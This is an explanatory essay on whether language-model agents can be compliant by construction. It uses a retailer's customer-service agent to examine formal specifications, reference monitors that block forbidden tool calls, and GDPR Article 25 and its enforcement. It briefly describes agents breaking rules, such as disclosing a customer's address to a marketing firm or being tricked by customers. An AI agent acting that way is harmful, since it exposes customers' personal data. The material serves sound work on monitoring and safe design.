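# Can probabilistic language-model agents be compliant by construction?

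## What a guarantee by construction is, and why language-model agents make it difficult

A system is compliant by construction if its design alone ensures that it never breaks the rules that apply to it, given stated assumptions about its parts and surroundings. For example, a vending machine might open its hatch only when the coin counter reaches the price. As long as the hatch and the counter work, the owner doesn't need to watch customers or audit sales to know that every can was paid for. Software engineers have pursued such guarantees since the 1960s, and privacy regulators began to promote a related idea in the 1990s. It is much less clear whether such a guarantee can extend to language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as reading a database or sending an email, and nearly everything the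 model writes depends partly on chance.

### How an agent works

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after the words "Your parcel will arrive on" the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.7 and "Wednesday" 0.2. About seven runs in ten will continue with Tuesday and two in ten with Wednesday, whatever the courier's real schedule. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long replies can vary even when each token is nearly certain. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, the reply made up of those tokens appears in only about 13% of runs. A setting called temperature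 controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one.

Developers turn this text into action by fixing a format for tool calls, which are structured requests to run one action with its arguments. They describe the available tools in the model's input, and when the model outputs a tool call, ordinary software runs the action and adds the result to the text. For example, a retailer's customer-service agent might be able to check a customer's identity, open orders, contact the courier and send email. When a customer asks where her parcel is, the model produces calls to check her identity, then open her order, then query the courier's system, and finally writes her a reply. The model computes its next probabilities from the text so far, including these results, so one different draw near the start can change every later step.

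The retailer sets four rules for this agent. It must verify the customer before opening an order (the identity rule), send addresses only to the contracted courier (the address rule), use only the data the request needs (the necessity rule), and say nothing false about a person (the accuracy rule).

### Traces, specifications and the four rules

Checking any of these rules requires a record of what the agent did. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a framework for planning and policing agents' actions, use an execution trace: the ordered list of the tools that the agent invoked, with the arguments and the result of each call. A specification is a rule written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a trace satisfies it. One of their examples comes from an airline, whose agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of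 it. The retailer's identity rule has the same shape:

∀ c : OpenOrder. ∃ c′ : VerifyCustomer. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.customer = c.customer ∧ c′.result = true

In words: for every call c that opens an order, there is an earlier call c′ that verified the same customer and succeeded.

The identity rule is also a safety property, meaning a rule that something must never happen, whose violation can be identified at a definite point in the trace. Once the agent has opened an order for an unverified customer, nothing it does later can undo the violation. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a monitor based on the same idea, which reports a violation only when no continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. The paper contrasts this with a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, which no finite trace can show to be broken because payment might still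 come. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses "safety property" more loosely, for any formula in temporal logic (the logic of order in time). The narrower sense is the useful one here, because a program can prevent a violation of such a rule by refusing the next action.

Unlike the identity rule, which concerns the order of actions, the address rule concerns the movement of data. If the agent reads an address from an order and pastes it into an email to a marketing firm, each call may look ordinary on its own, but passing the address from one to the other breaks the rule. He and colleagues express such connections with a value-flow relation, which holds when an argument of one call depends on the result of an earlier one. They use it to require that a refund amount come from a reservation the agent has looked up. The address rule would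 use the same relation to forbid the email's contents from depending on the address in the order.

The necessity rule calls for contextual judgement. An agent may need a customer's date of birth when she orders wine but not when she asks about a parcel. The trace shows that the agent read the field, but whether it needed to depends on what she wanted. Alamdari and colleagues handle such propositions with a labelling function, which maps the conversation so far to the statements that are true of it, for instance that the agent greeted the customer warmly. The labeller may be a language model, but their proof that the monitor's verdicts are sound assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes.

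The accuracy rule concerns whether a statement is true. "Your last payment bounced" can be false even if the agent verified the customer, kept her address where it belonged and read only what it needed. It can be false even if it matches the retailer's database, since the database may be wrong. The rule matters in practice. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites complaints alleging that OpenAI failed to ensure the accuracy of personal data in ChatGPT. Alamdari and colleagues point to the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

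Phrasing all four rules as things that must never happen makes them look like safety properties, but it does not give a program a way to detect a breach.

### From correct programs to privacy by design

Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, proposed deriving a program from its specification, instead of the usual practice of writing it first and checking it afterwards. In his example, two processes share a buffer. One puts portions of information in and the other takes them out, and the second must never take from an empty buffer. If n is the number of portions in the buffer, the requirement is n ≥ 0. Adding a portion never breaks this requirement, and removing one breaks it only when n = 0, so the program must postpone removals until n ≥ 1. The argument holds however fast either process runs, so there is no need to test different speeds. Dijkstra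 reported that he and his colleagues had built an entire multiprogramming system, one that runs several programs at once, in this way. Engineers came to call the wider approach correctness by construction. According to the software engineer Anthony Hall (2019), testing then serves to confirm that the software works, and the evidence that certifiers want is a by-product of building it.

Privacy specialists reached a similar idea separately. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (2023) starts with the cryptographer David Chaum, whose work on anonymous communication and untraceable payments in the early 1980s used technology to address privacy problems that technology had created. In 1995 the office of Ann Cavoukian, the privacy regulator of the Canadian province of Ontario, and the Dutch data protection authority published a joint report on "privacy-enhancing technologies".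 Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design* (2009) lists what followed: a toll highway with anonymous billing accounts in 1997, a paper on privacy criteria for "intelligent software agents" in 1998–99, and a project with IBM in 2004 on a markup language that would let computers apply Ontario's privacy statute automatically. Cavoukian dates her own use of the term "privacy by design" to the 1990s. Dewitte says Peter Hope-Tindall coined it in 1998 and Cavoukian popularized it from 2009 through seven principles. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, Cavoukian calls for preventing privacy breaches before they happen and for privacy that is "not bolted on as an add-on, after the fact".

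Cavoukian's principles only partly resemble Dijkstra's programme. His requirement was an inequality, which a program either maintains or does not. Her principles apply to business practices and buildings as well as software, and they include data minimisation and accuracy, for which she gives no formula. Courts had meanwhile begun to treat bad design as a legal failing. In *I v. Finland* (2008), which Dewitte describes, a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her medical file, but could not prove it because the patient register logged only the five most recent consultations. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her. Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then made data protection by design a general duty. Soon afterwards, computer scientists tried to join the two traditions. *Is Privacy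 by Construction Possible?* (2018) asked how much of privacy by design could become privacy by construction. In *Position: GDPR Compliance by Construction* (2019), Schwarzkopf, Kohler and colleagues argued for building users' control over their data into data systems, instead of relying on manual work and retrofits.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The word "guarantee" has more than one meaning because of the two traditions, and a retailer buying an agent could hear it used for three quite different claims.

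In Dijkstra's sense, a guarantee by construction means that every trace possible under the stated assumptions satisfies the specification, so a single counterexample refutes it. The guarantee is only as useful as its assumptions are sound. For the identity rule, these would include that the identity check succeeds only for genuine customers and that the agent has no other way into the order database. The guarantee also assumes that the specification captures what the retailer owes its customers. *PolicyBank* (2026) criticises enforcement frameworks for taking the specification to be complete and correct, because they then faithfully enforce a flawed version of any policy that has gaps. If the retailer's engineers wrote the identity rule for orders and forgot about invoices, the agent could show a stranger's invoice to anyone and the guarantee would still hold.

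Under the statistical meaning, runs break the rule with at most a stated probability. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, offers a clear case. The "DbC" of the title is design by contract, a method in which each software component carries explicit conditions on its inputs and outputs. Leoveanu-Condrei wraps such conditions around every call to a language model, and when an output fails a check the layer sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. Whether a given call ends up meeting its contract remains a matter of chance, so the measure of success is the share of N independent runs in which every check passes:

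P_succ = (1/N) · (number of runs in which all checks pass)

If the repairs fail, the layer can return a safe default or hand over the raw output. With the second option, the contract measures and improves behaviour but does not rule out a breach. Lowering the violation rate can still matter a great deal. A retailer that handles 20,000 conversations a day should expect about 20 violations a day if the rate is one in a thousand runs, and about seven a year if it is one in a million. But the rate applies to a particular population of runs, and customers who try to trick the agent may be much more common in practice than in the test set.

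A lawyer may instead mean that the operator took the measures the law requires. This is a claim about the conduct of the controller, which under the GDPR is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The relevant evidence is what the controller assessed, chose and documented. Outcomes alone don't show compliance in this sense, because a careful controller can still have a run that goes wrong, and a careless one can go years without a failure.

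If the first claim is true, so is the second, with the probability set to zero, as long as both concern the same rule and rest on the same assumptions. Neither is enough to establish the legal claim, and meeting the legal standard doesn't prove anything about every possible run.

### Randomness and the missing specification

Random sampling does not always prevent the guarantee in the first claim, and removing the randomness would not produce it. Sampling looks like the obvious obstacle because a model that draws its next step at random seems bound to draw a forbidden one eventually.

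Engineers can already remove this variation. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough, because most services still return varying answers to the same prompt. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and that batch size slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy for SGLang, a program for running language models. The remedy combines calculations that do not depend on batch size with a fixed seed for each request, which makes even the random draws repeatable, but it slows the system by about 34% on average. This would be useful to the retailer, because an engineer could replay a failed conversation exactly.

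Making the agent deterministic would not make it compliant. If a misspelling in a customer's message leads a deterministic agent to open an order without verification, the same message will lead it to do so every time, and the retailer will learn of the fault only when somebody sends that message. The retailer cannot test every possible message, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens, even before counting the rest of the conversation.

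A program can be proved correct even when chance affects what it does. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced program components whose starting state does not fully determine their final state, together with a calculus for deriving correct programs from them. The proof must cover every permitted choice, so it holds whichever choice occurs. The same is true of an agent inside a sound filter. Suppose a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks every action before it runs, allows an action only if the trace extended by that action still satisfies the identity rule. The empty trace satisfies the rule because it contains no opened orders, and each permitted action leads from a satisfying trace to another satisfying trace. By induction, every trace satisfies the rule, and the argument does not depend on the model's probabilities.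 A worse model would make the monitor block more often and the agent less helpful, but it could not cause a forbidden action. *Soteria*, by He and colleagues, relies on this reasoning because its model may stray from a plan that a program has already verified. A monitor blocks any call that would break a specification, and the paper reports no violations across 207 tasks with four different models.

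The harder problem is that nobody has a usable specification of the model's own behaviour over all inputs. The model's weights are a complete description in one sense, since they define an exact function from text to probabilities. Alamdari and colleagues treat the model as such a function and write o_t = M(h_t), where h_t is the whole history of inputs and outputs up to step t. But nobody can prove from M that, for every history, the output will contain no false statement about a customer. Dijkstra could show that only one action in his program ever lowered n and put a condition in front of it, but a network with billions of weights has no single line where a false statement originates.

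The agent's tools are easier to reason about than its model. In *Soteria*, each tool has a contract. A payment tool, for example, requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and in return guarantees a confirmation number. An engineer can rely on that contract without looking inside the tool, and can detect a breach by checking the result. A similar contract for the model might state that, in every conversation, each sentence about the customer is true. That contract is easy to write, but no known method shows that a model meets it. The necessity rule is hard even to write as a contract, because "needs" has no agreed formal meaning. Putting the four rules into the model's instructions probably makes compliance more likely, but it does not supply a contract. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) observes that guardrails made of prompts or classifiers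 offer no formal guarantees. For now, an engineer who wants the first kind of guarantee has to get it from the components around the model.

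## What Article 25 of the GDPR requires, and how it has been enforced

Article 25 of the GDPR makes privacy by design a legal duty. Its first paragraph requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, a term that covers almost any use of personal data from collection to deletion. The second requires protective default settings, and the third lets controllers use certification as evidence of compliance. The retailer is the controller for its customers' data, so it has this duty whether a person, an ordinary program or a language-model agent answers the customers.

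On the better-supported reading, Article 25 requires controllers to take measures that are adequate for the risk, keep them under review, and be able to defend them with evidence. This is weaker than requiring compliance by construction, though Article 25 comes closer to that than any other GDPR provision.

### "Appropriate" and "effective" measures

Article 25(1) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner". The measures must also provide the safeguards needed to meet the GDPR's other requirements and protect people's rights under it. Article 5 lists the principles, and each of the retailer's four rules applies at least one of them. The identity rule applies the principle of confidentiality, the necessity rule applies data minimisation, and the accuracy rule applies accuracy. The address rule applies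 confidentiality and purpose limitation, which restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the one they were collected for.

The main guide to this wording is *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB reads "measure" broadly, to include advanced technology, basic staff training and contract terms that require a supplier to minimise data. A monitor in front of the retailer's order database would count, as would a course for the employees who handle complaints about the agent. A measure is appropriate if it suits its purpose, which is to implement the data protection principles, so the EDPB treats appropriateness and effectiveness as closely related.

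Article 25 prescribes no specific measures, so controllers may choose their own. But the EDPB takes the requirement of effectiveness to mean that the measures must fit the particular processing and that controllers must be able to show they work. It suggests indicators such as the percentage of false positives or false negatives, a fall in complaints, or an expert assessment, and it accepts a reasoned explanation as an alternative. The inclusion of error rates suggests that a measure can be effective without being error-free. Statistical guarantees can therefore support a legal guarantee, as evidence that a measure works.

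### What the controller must weigh

When choosing measures under Article 25, the controller must consider the "state of the art", the cost of the measures, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people.

The EDPB takes "state of the art" to mean the current progress in technology that is available on the market, so a method that exists only as a research prototype probably lies beyond it. Once suppliers sell reference monitors for agents, however, a retailer without one will have to explain why. The EDPB warns that a measure that once gave adequate protection may become inadequate as technology advances, and that a controller who fails to keep up may fall out of compliance. Dijkstra's kind of guarantee, a proof about a program, stays valid as long as its assumptions hold, but a design that satisfies Article 25 today can fail it in three years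 even if its code hasn't changed.

Cost includes staff time as well as money. The EDPB allows a controller to choose a cheaper measure that works equally well, but not to cite cost as a reason for leaving the principles unprotected. Authorities seem to have taken the same view. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023), a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes an Italian case about a whistleblowing application at Bologna airport. The airport company argued that encrypting the reports would cost too much and that only a few technicians could see them. The authority rejected both arguments and fined the company 40,000 euros.

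The "nature" of processing means its inherent characteristics, and the EDPB's examples include "unpredictable processing". The EDPB wrote this in 2020, before language-model agents were in common use, but the description fits them well. Variable output is a known characteristic of the means a retailer chooses when it uses such an agent. The retailer's safeguards therefore have to reflect it, and the retailer could hardly argue that it is an accident outside its control.

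Risk depends on both likelihood and severity, and a violation rate measures only likelihood. Suppose the agent breaks the accuracy rule and the identity rule in one conversation in 10,000 each, or about twice a day for each rule at 20,000 conversations a day. The harm is slight and easily corrected if the accuracy failures misdate a customer's last purchase, but the same rate is intolerable if the identity failures include showing a woman's new address to a former partner who is stalking her. The EDPB expects controllers to assess likelihood and severity case by case, even when they use standard checklists. A single target rate for all four rules would therefore be hard to justify.

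### Two moments, and protection by default

The duty applies both when the controller decides how the processing will work and throughout the processing itself. According to the EDPB, the first stage includes procuring software and services, so the retailer's duty begins while it is still comparing models and agent platforms. During processing, the controller must review whether its measures still work. The duty also covers older systems. If a controller cannot make one comply, the EDPB says it may not use that system for personal data.

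The second moment matters a great deal for an agent because the model's supplier may replace the model, the retailer's engineers may add a tool, and customers may learn new ways of tricking the agent. Any of these changes can undermine a test result from the month before.

Article 25(2) adds protection by default, which means that the controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, without the individual having to do anything. The limit covers how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores them and who can access them. The EDPB gives the example of a bookshop whose web form requires a date of birth, a phone number and a home address from every customer. Someone who pays in advance for a printed book needs to give only the address, and someone who downloads an e-book needs to give none of the three, so the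 owner makes separate forms for printed books and e-books.

A similar step would help with the retailer's necessity rule. If the tool that opens an order returns the complete customer record, the agent receives the customer's date of birth every time she asks about a parcel, even if the reply never mentions it. An engineer can write a narrower tool that returns only the parcel's status. That tool's output doesn't depend on any random draw by the model, so this part of the duty is well suited to a guarantee by construction. The retailer still has to decide which purposes justify which fields, and the model may still pick the broader tool when the narrower one would do.

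The EDPB tells controllers that use third-party software to assess it and switch off functions that lack a legal basis or don't fit the purpose. On an agent platform, long-term memory of every conversation would be an obvious candidate for switching off.

To reduce inaccurate data, the EDPB's guidelines also include a recommendation to use design features such as short predetermined choices in place of free-text fields. The retailer could have the agent select from approved messages about payments and deliveries, with values filled in from the database, and use free text for everything else. This would prevent the model from inventing a bounced payment in those messages. It would not help if the database were wrong, and customers would probably find the agent less useful.

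### Certification as evidence

Under Article 25(3), a controller may use an approved certification to help demonstrate compliance. The EDPB says that authorities must take a certificate into account, but that the controller remains responsible for monitoring and improving its processing afterwards. The certifier approves a processing operation by a particular controller or processor, so a certificate for the model company's own operations would provide little information about what the retailer's agent does with an order database.

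Meeting a technical standard is even weaker evidence of compliance. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization adopted ISO 31700, which sets 30 requirements for privacy by design in consumer products. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that meeting the standard is not the same as complying with the GDPR, though it may help a firm argue that it complies.

### Who carries the duty when the model belongs to someone else

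Article 25 binds controllers. The GDPR addresses producers of products and services only in Recital 78, part of its explanatory preamble, under which they "should be encouraged" to consider data protection in their designs. The distinction makes some sense, because the same software may be harmless when one firm uses it and unlawful when another does.

A retailer that builds its agent on another company's model is responsible for the agent's design, even though it cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data. Its supplier is usually a processor, meaning an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), assigns that role to a company that supplies the agent as a service and processes customers' data within the controller's original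 purpose. Retraining the supplier's models on the conversations is a different purpose, and the AEPD expects the controller to be diligent in controlling such reuse.

Two enforcement cases summarised by Michelakaki and Barros Vale show how authorities have treated reliance on a supplier. In Poland, intruders took the personal data of 137,314 customers of the energy company Fortum after its processor, PIKA, failed to secure a new system. The Polish authority found that Fortum had breached Article 25(1) by not supervising or auditing PIKA's work. In Belgium, the federal finance service put a library of tax documents online with a Microsoft login, which Microsoft then made compulsory. The Belgian authority held that the finance service was still the responsible controller because it had chosen Microsoft's product, but Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the authority found no breach of Article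 25 because Microsoft had made the change unilaterally. The Belgian case might help a retailer whose supplier replaces one model with another without notice, but the Polish case suggests that the retailer should still check what its supplier does.

In practice the retailer has to get its assurance from the contract and its own tests. The EDPB advises controllers to require that suppliers demonstrate how their products support compliance, for instance with performance indicators, and that suppliers tell them about changes in the state of the art that affect the measures in place. It also tells controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems make compliance impossible, and it holds small businesses to the same standard. A small shop negotiating with a large AI company may not get any of these terms, in which case it can only limit what the agent can do or not use it.

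The GDPR still applies to the model company. Michelakaki and Barros Vale point out that a firm that acts as a processor for its customers may have been a controller earlier, when it developed the product. If so, it owes the Article 25 duty for its own use of personal data in development, separately from what the retailer later does with the model.

### A required result or reasonable measures

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 25 imposes an obligation of result or an obligation of means, a distinction Dewitte explains in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (2024). Under an obligation of result, failure to reach the objective would itself be a breach, excused only by an event such as force majeure. Under an obligation of means, the controller must make the efforts that a reasonable controller would make in similar circumstances, so an authority has to assess its diligence. One conversation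 in which the agent opens a stranger's order could be enough to put the design in breach under the first reading, while under the second the authority would have to examine what the retailer had done to prevent it.

The case for an obligation of result rests mainly on the word "effective". In a 2018 article that Dewitte discusses, Lina Jasmontaite and her co-authors argue that controllers may choose any measures as long as these actually achieve data protection by design. Some of the EDPB's language also supports this reading. In its discussion of cost, the EDPB says the chosen measures must ensure that the planned processing does not violate the principles, whatever the expense.

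Dewitte rejects this reading because the law makes appropriateness depend on risk, cost and the state of the art, which would be irrelevant if only the outcome counted. He also cites the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, which described Articles 25 and 32 as introducing obligations of means and told authorities to ask whether the controller had done what one could expect of it. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a similar view in a decision against Meta, writing that Article 25(1) "does not impose a strict liability standard" and that an undesired outcome does not necessarily indicate an infringement.

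The DPC still fined Meta 265 million euros, 150 million of it for infringing Article 25(1). Facebook had tools that let users find friends by entering a phone number or email address. People used them to match numbers with profiles in bulk, and a dataset covering 533 million users later appeared online. Meta pointed to its limits on the rate of searches and its dedicated anti-scraping team. Michelakaki and Barros Vale recount that the DPC identified further measures Meta could have adopted, such as returning several near matches instead of the exact one. An obligation of means can therefore be demanding when the authority can name a practical measure that the controller left out.

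The most authoritative ruling on the question concerns provisions neighbouring Article 25. In 2019 attackers broke into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data from it appeared on the internet. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva, about 510 euros, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21.

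The Court held that unauthorised access or disclosure by a third party does not by itself show that the controller's measures were inappropriate. It was interpreting Article 24, the general duty to ensure and demonstrate compliance, and Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. In its view, these provisions require controllers to manage risk, not to eliminate it. Controllers must adopt measures to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". The Court added that a duty to demonstrate that measures are appropriate would make no sense if the law required controllers to prevent every breach.

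The Court of Justice held that, in an action for damages, the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. It reasoned that if claimants had to prove the measures were inappropriate, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect, contrary to EU lawmakers' aim of strengthening people's rights and controllers' obligations. National judges must examine the substance of the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report can help, but the judge may not treat it as automatically decisive. An attack by outsiders excuses the controller only if the controller proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

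Dewitte treats the judgment as confirming his reading of Article 25. The inference is reasonable, since Articles 25 and 32 share the same balancing factors and the Court's argument about demonstrating compliance would apply to both. But the Court did not interpret Article 25, whose demand for effectiveness Jasmontaite and her co-authors rely on. It also answered a question about wrongful acts by third parties, such as criminals who break into a database. The judgment leaves open how much a disclosure proves when the controller's own system makes it, as when an agent pastes an address into an email to a marketing firm with no attacker involved.

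Article 25 seems better read as an obligation of means, so a retailer may comply without proving that no run of its agent can break a rule. But the retailer would struggle to show that it had done what was possible if a simple check outside the model would have made the violation impossible and such checks were sold at a modest price. The legal standard may therefore come close to requiring a guarantee by construction for the identity rule. No such guarantee is available for the accuracy rule, so the retailer would have to rely on tests, corrections and limits on what the agent may say.

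Even then, Article 25 is only one of the relevant provisions. A run that discloses a customer's data may breach the confidentiality principle or lack a legal basis, and a good overall design wouldn't necessarily excuse either violation.

### The record of enforcement up to 2023

Two reviews cover the early years. One, by Michelakaki and Barros Vale, examined 82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings from the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, all released before March 2023. They had found more than 150 decisions by authorities that mentioned Article 25 and selected those they considered most important for their facts, reasoning or consequences. Their sample is therefore useful for studying how authorities argue, but not for estimating how often controllers win or how large a typical fine is. It also predates the wide use of agents.

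The authorities disagreed about how far Article 25 is preventive. Some were reluctant to find a breach when an incident was isolated or when no Article 5 principle had yet been violated. Others applied the article before any other violation had occurred, or even before the processing had begun. In one case, the telecoms company Iliad made new customers tick one box to both accept its terms and consent to marketing. Iliad had not used the data for marketing, but the Italian authority still found the sign-up process contrary to Article 25 and issued a warning. This disagreement matters for agents that rarely fail, because some authorities might overlook a single bad conversation, while others might object to an unguarded tool that no customer has yet abused.

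Michelakaki and Barros Vale also found most authorities unwilling to specify what an appropriate measure would be, so controllers can more easily learn which measures were insufficient than which would have been enough.

Dewitte reviewed a larger set of 177 administrative and judicial decisions, issued by 26 authorities in 24 countries up to the end of 2023. The largest group concerned missing or inadequate risk assessments. Others concerned poor documentation, absent internal policies, weak access controls, lack of encryption, too little testing and insufficient training. Several of these failings could easily occur with an agent. Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary had set up its systems so that operators could move between them and see the data of all riders, whichever order they were handling. St. Olavs Hospital in Norway, much like the Finnish hospital in *I v. Finland*, had not logged activity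 on certain files and so could not tell who had opened them. The Irish Credit Bureau had not recorded changes to its code together with the results of the tests that should have preceded them. A retailer that updates its agent's instructions every week without rerunning its tests would be open to the same criticism.

### Instagram's defaults and a list of people in quarantine

The largest fine among these cases came from the DPC's investigation of Instagram, which began in September 2020. Meta's Irish company, then called Facebook Ireland, allowed children to switch to "business accounts". Until 2019, these accounts had to display contact details publicly. New Instagram accounts were also public by default.

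The DPC assessed each of these two operations against the factors in Article 25. It considered their scope very wide, because an unlimited audience could see the information, and it criticised Facebook's stated purposes as simplistic and open-ended. It treated risk as the possibility of harm, so it did not need to show that anyone had hurt a particular child. The possible harms it identified included sexual exploitation, fraud and impersonation. Facebook had taken some precautions, such as restricting direct messages to minors, but the DPC found that these dealt with problems after they arose and did too little to prevent them. Facebook had not limited who could see the contact details or made it clear to children that switching would publish them.

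The DPC imposed ten fines totalling 405 million euros. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that three of them, totalling 75 million euros, were for breaches of Article 25. The fault was in the design, and it affected all child users in the same way. Anyone could have found the problem by reading the settings, without running any tests.

A Polish case from the pandemic is closer to the difficulty with agents, because the company had failed to guard against what authorised people might do. A waste management company held a list of addresses where people were in quarantine, and the list reached unauthorised recipients. The company had foreseen that employees might steal or remove data. It had trained its staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, encrypted its systems and installed alarms. The Polish authority found these measures too general, because they didn't address an authorised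 employee who left a printed list on a desk, or who photographed it and shared the picture. In the authority's view, the company should have considered how sensitive the data was and that human behaviour is itself a source of risk. The authority found a breach of Article 25(1), issued a reprimand and ordered the company to inform the people affected.

Any employer can predict that an employee will eventually leave a list on a desk, even if nobody can predict who or when. It is just as predictable that a language model with legitimate access to an order will eventually put an address in the wrong email. If authorities applied the Polish reasoning to agents, encryption and a confidentiality clause in the prompt would not be enough. The retailer would need a measure aimed at this failure, such as a check on the recipient of every message that contains an address.

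### The chatbot cases

The best-known decisions on chatbots concern more conventional faults. In April 2025 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective way to keep out minors, who were not supposed to use the service. The finding on age checks is the one most plainly about design. A July 2026 decision on Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, applied Article 25(2), the paragraph on defaults.

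In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI over the legal basis for training ChatGPT, transparency, an unreported data breach and the lack of age verification. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, so the annulment does not show whether ChatGPT's design was adequate.

Neither the Replika findings nor those against OpenAI depended on the randomness of the model's outputs. A missing age check affects every conversation, just as a public-by-default setting affects every child. These cases therefore give little guidance on how Article 25 applies to a design that fails in one conversation out of 10,000.

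### Spain's guidance on agents

The AEPD's guidance of February 2026 deals directly with that kind of system, though it is advice and not a decision in a case. It restates the duty of protection by design in the usual terms of state of the art, cost, context and risk. When the guidance appeared, Article 25 had not been changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

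The AEPD lists "non-repeatable behavior" among the vulnerabilities of agents. A small difference, such as one changed token or a delayed reply from another service, can change an agent's whole plan and the sequence of actions it takes. This makes errors harder to reproduce and correct. It also weakens checks before deployment, including audits and regression tests (which rerun old test cases after a change), because the same input may lead to different actions later. The AEPD attributes the problem to implementations that lack control over their information sources, services, software versions and memory, rather than to anything inherent in agents, but it accepts that such control becomes harder as systems grow more complex.

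That diagnosis is right about repeatability, because engineers can fix an agent's random draws and record everything else, but making an agent repeatable does not by itself make it compliant.

The AEPD's proposed remedy is for the controller to record the inputs behind a decision, the data passed between intermediate steps, and settings such as the temperature and the random seed, so that it can feed these back into the agent and test it. This is useful mainly for investigation. If a customer complained that the agent told a stranger where she lives, the retailer could replay the conversation, find the step at which the agent skipped verification, and check whether a correction works. If the retailer later had to prove in court that its measures were appropriate, the record would also be much better evidence than a general description of its safeguards.

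Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, because a complete trace of a customer-service conversation contains personal data. The AEPD advises controllers to log only what they need for traceability and security, to replace users' identities with pseudonyms, and to set expiry periods. The retailer has to balance its ability to replay old failures against the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation. It might keep full traces for a few weeks and only the tool calls and verdicts after that.

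Other measures in the guidance act on the agent before or during a run. They include lists of permitted services, checks on the arguments of tool calls, human approval for tools with serious effects, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it loops or starts to access data in bulk. The controller should decide when updates go live and be able to reverse them. The AEPD warns against adding measures without evidence that each serves a purpose, and against blaming a human supervisor when the design is at fault.

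The AEPD's advice on governance is to "accept the possibility of failure". It argues that errors become more likely as processing grows more complex, until an organisation has to assume that they will occur. Controllers should therefore design for safe failure, so that a mistake does limited damage and people know how to respond. In the same document, the AEPD also asks that an agent maintain "full control, traceability and explainability" of its operations, which is in tension with accepting failure. The two demands are easiest to reconcile if full control applies to what engineers can control, such as permissions, tools and records, and the expectation of failure applies to the model's output.

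To make failures safer, the retailer might let the agent open only one order at a time, so that a mistaken verification exposes one customer rather than thousands. It might also hold emails to unfamiliar recipients for a few minutes before sending them, and give customers an easy way to have false statements corrected.

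## Turning legal duties into rules a machine can check

Before the retailer can put a check between its agent and the order database, somebody has to state exactly what the check should look for. Formal compliance engineering does this for legal duties. An engineer chooses events that a computer system can record, writes the duty as a logical formula over sequences of those events, and has a program detect violations in the log or prevent them. The method suits duties about who did what and in which order. It is much weaker on duties that depend on whether something was necessary or true, and an agent that writes free text faces those duties in almost every conversation.

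### Choosing events and writing the formula

In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) identify an action that triggers a duty and the action the law requires in response, give each a name and arguments, and write the required connection as a formula. Article 6(1) of the GDPR, for example, allows a controller to process personal data only with consent or on another legal ground, such as a contract. Their formula requires that whenever the system uses a person's data, the person has already consented or the organisation has already claimed another legal ground. Because people have the right to withdraw consent, the paper also uses an operator called "since" to require that the person consented at some point and has not withdrawn consent since then.

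They use a language called metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means it can express intervals such as 30 days, and "first-order" means its variables can range over every customer and every item of data, so the engineer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each.

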